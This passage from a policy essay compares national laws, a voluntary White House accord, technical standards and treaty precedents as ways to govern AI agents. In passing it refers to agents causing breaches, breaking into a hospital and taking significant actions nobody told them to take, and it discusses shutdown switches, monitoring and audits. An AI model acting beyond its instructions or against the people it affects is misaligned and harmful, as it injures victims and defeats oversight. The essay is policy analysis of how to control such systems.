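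California's definition of a critical incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not have covered the Medicare breach. If it had, OpenAI would have had to tell California officials, who had no duty to tell the Australian government. Neither California nor New York requires developers to be able to shut their models down. California's legislature passed such a requirement in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state laws may not last, because Congress could override them and Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

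China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. They apply only to services for the public in mainland China and are mostly about content, including political content. Companies may have to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before launching such a service. The rules would not cover a Chinese company that sold a purchasing agent only to hospitals in Kenya.

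China's export controls may soon cover more of the technologies that worry other countries. In October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the control list, 23 of them in AI, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The proposal would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find security flaws. But a government can relax its own export controls at any time, and the other countries they protect would have no legal grounds to object.

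South Korea's new rules suggest that tight reporting deadlines are feasible. Since 1 October, covered providers have had to report cybersecurity incidents within 24 hours, the same limit as in the draft clause on agents above. But the reports go to the Korean authorities, and a foreign government learns of an incident only if those authorities choose to share it.

### Do companies follow the strictest rule everywhere?

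Supporters of national laws often say that a global treaty is unnecessary because companies will adopt the strictest large market's standard worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". This happened with phone chargers. The EU required phones sold there to have USB-C charging ports from the end of 2024, and Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023 because making two kinds of phone would have been inconvenient.

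Whether a national or regional law changes what a company does elsewhere depends on how easily the company can treat customers in different places differently. When the EU's data protection law was about to take effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that the law would not cover about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America. After Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI brought it back four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check for Italian users.

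AI companies have also withheld products. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones in 2024, citing EU competition law, and released them the following spring. Meta's licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that could process images barred people and companies based in the EU from using them directly.

Some invented figures show when a company would follow a European law everywhere, follow it only in Europe, or leave Europe. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year in Europe and $3 billion elsewhere. If European law requires a $10 million test before release, the developer will pay for the test once and sell the same model everywhere. If the law instead makes it disable a feature that brings in 5% of its revenue, disabling the feature everywhere would cost $200 million a year. Disabling it only in Europe would cost $50 million, plus perhaps $20 million to maintain a separate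 version, so customers elsewhere would keep the feature. If complying cost more than the $1 billion it earns in Europe, the developer would leave.

By this reasoning, tests for biological misuse are likely to spread, because a developer tests a model once and the results are useful everywhere. Companies may also build a shutdown switch into products they sell outside Europe, but European law cannot make them use it when the victim is in Brazil. Incident reporting is the easiest duty to confine to one market, since a company can send reports only to the regulators that require them.

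Withholding a model from a market also does little to protect the people there. An agent running on a Llama model in another country can still break into a hospital in Lyon. The strictest rule therefore helps much more when companies comply with it than when they stay out of the market.

### Six companies and one page

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary, though Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* calls it "morally binding". Each company promises four layers of control:

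- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone acts on them.

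The accord is better than the Council of Europe's convention on one point, because it clearly covers training. It would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor might well have found that staff let the run continue after the 27 June alarm, and the board committee would have been expected to act.

But the auditor reports to the company. The four layers do not require anyone to warn a victim, inform a government or publish the findings, and they do not mention shutdown. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. So each company can pick its own auditor and, at least until the companies agree on standards, decide what counts as a pass. A company faces no penalty for ignoring the result. Chinese developers did not sign, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, which host models for many customers.

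Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, still considers the accord a positive step in many ways because it offers a path to self-regulation. Companies can change their own rules faster than any treaty body. That speed is useful for something like biology filters, where a company may need to correct a mistake within days, but self-regulation is much less reassuring when safety would mean a company losing its lead over a rival.

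Federal agencies have since added some detail. On 16 October, three of them published ten practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take. The practices cover training and evaluation, from preparation to reporting, but are also voluntary. A week earlier, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had called on companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

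### Who writes the standards

A technical standard can settle details that would take diplomats years, such as the format of an agent's identifier. In July the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) launched a group on identity and trust for people and AI agents, backed by 54 governments. Its work feeds into the committee that writes the ITU's security standards. According to Biometric Update, the number of projects on agents in that committee has grown from 8 to 25 in a year. They include projects on monitoring agents' behaviour, keeping records that auditors can check, and suspending agents.

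Poorer countries are better represented there than in most AI diplomacy. Of the 42 national delegations at the committee's June meeting, 29 came from countries that borrow from the World Bank. They may still have less influence than companies and rich governments, which can usually send more engineers.

In October the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on protecting AI systems from threats such as model theft and manipulated training data. The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has asked companies how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents. The Paris Call relies on an international network of public institutes to measure and evaluate advanced AI.

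A standard binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it. On 14 October the EU listed EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. It describes how a developer of a high-risk system should manage quality and monitor the product after sale. Companies don't have to follow it, but regulators presume that those that do have met the corresponding parts of the law. Contracts can have a similar effect. Shops, for example, follow the card industry's security standard because the card companies require it.

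Standards for incident reports have made less progress, partly because governments like to receive reports through their own offices. Even inside the EU, national governments agreed in October to push for separate national entry points for reports of cyber and data incidents, instead of the single portal the Commission had proposed. A common form would still help, since a company could fill it in once and send it to ten governments.

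Governments also have to decide whether to accept each other's tests. If an institute in London tested a model for biological misuse, regulators in Tokyo could rely on the result only if they trusted the institute's methods. A shared standard makes the methods easier to trust, but a government can still reject a result it doesn't like.

### What each substitute covers

| Substitute | Whom it binds | Who checks | AI agents | Shutdown | Biological misuse |
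|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Nobody yet; later, states that ratify | National bodies and meetings of the parties | "Adequate" oversight, with wide exemptions | No | No |
| Paris Call | Nobody legally | Independent evaluators, under rules still to come | Tests for loss of control | A promise to make models interruptible | Tests |
| EU AI Act | Anyone selling in the EU | The Commission and national authorities | Yes, mostly after release | Withdrawal from the EU market | Yes, for the most capable models |
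| California and New York laws | Large frontier developers | State officials | Reports of serious incidents | No | Published safety plans |
| China's rules on generative AI | Services for the public in mainland China | Chinese regulators | Only as part of a covered service | Regulators can suspend a service | Not a main subject |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Auditors the companies choose | Controls against hacking | No | Internal monitoring |
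| Technical standards | Nobody, until a law or contract requires them | Depends on that law or contract | Identity, records and monitoring | Methods for suspending agents | Little in the standards described here |

If governments combined the best parts of these agreements, standards and laws, they would have a decent set of rules for an American company selling to Europeans. Coverage would be weakest in a country that hosts data centres but has no AI law of its own. An agent could run there without an identifier, and no one would have to stop it if a foreign government asked. DNA screening has the same gap.

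### Steps towards a treaty, or a reason not to bother

National rules can become treaties. In 1977 the United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials. American exporters complained that foreign competitors could still pay bribes, and in some countries deduct them from their taxes, so the United States pressed other governments to adopt the same rule. The members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and several other countries signed a binding convention in 1997. AI companies that must pay for tests in Europe will have a similar reason to want their rivals to pay for them too.

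Some of the existing agreements leave room for this. The Council of Europe's convention allows supplementary instruments, so its parties could add a protocol on agents. According to the White House accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to use its presidency to advance international standards for AI. That would bring the subject to a forum that, unlike Macron's meeting, includes China. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, was more cautious in November and stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

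But the bribery convention took twenty years, and voluntary promises can also delay a law. In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and the European Commission held off on binding limits to see whether they would keep the promise. The average in 2008 was still about 154 grams, and the EU passed a law the next year.

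The White House accord may be delaying regulation in the same way. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), a law firm's analysis, observes that the president endorsed corporate "self-policing" just as calls for regulation were growing. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A senator who doesn't want to vote on a treaty can now say that the companies have already agreed to audits.

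It is too early to know which effect will be stronger, but the carmakers' case suggests looking for a numerical target and a deadline. Their promise eventually led to a law because it had both, and regulators measured the emissions of new cars every year, so everyone could see that the industry had missed its target. The accord has no such number, so an AI company could fall well short of it without outsiders noticing. The Paris Call at least promises a public repository of test results. If its signatories also published how quickly each company stopped an agent in a drill and how long it took to warn the victims of an incident, governments could tell much more easily whether voluntary rules were working.
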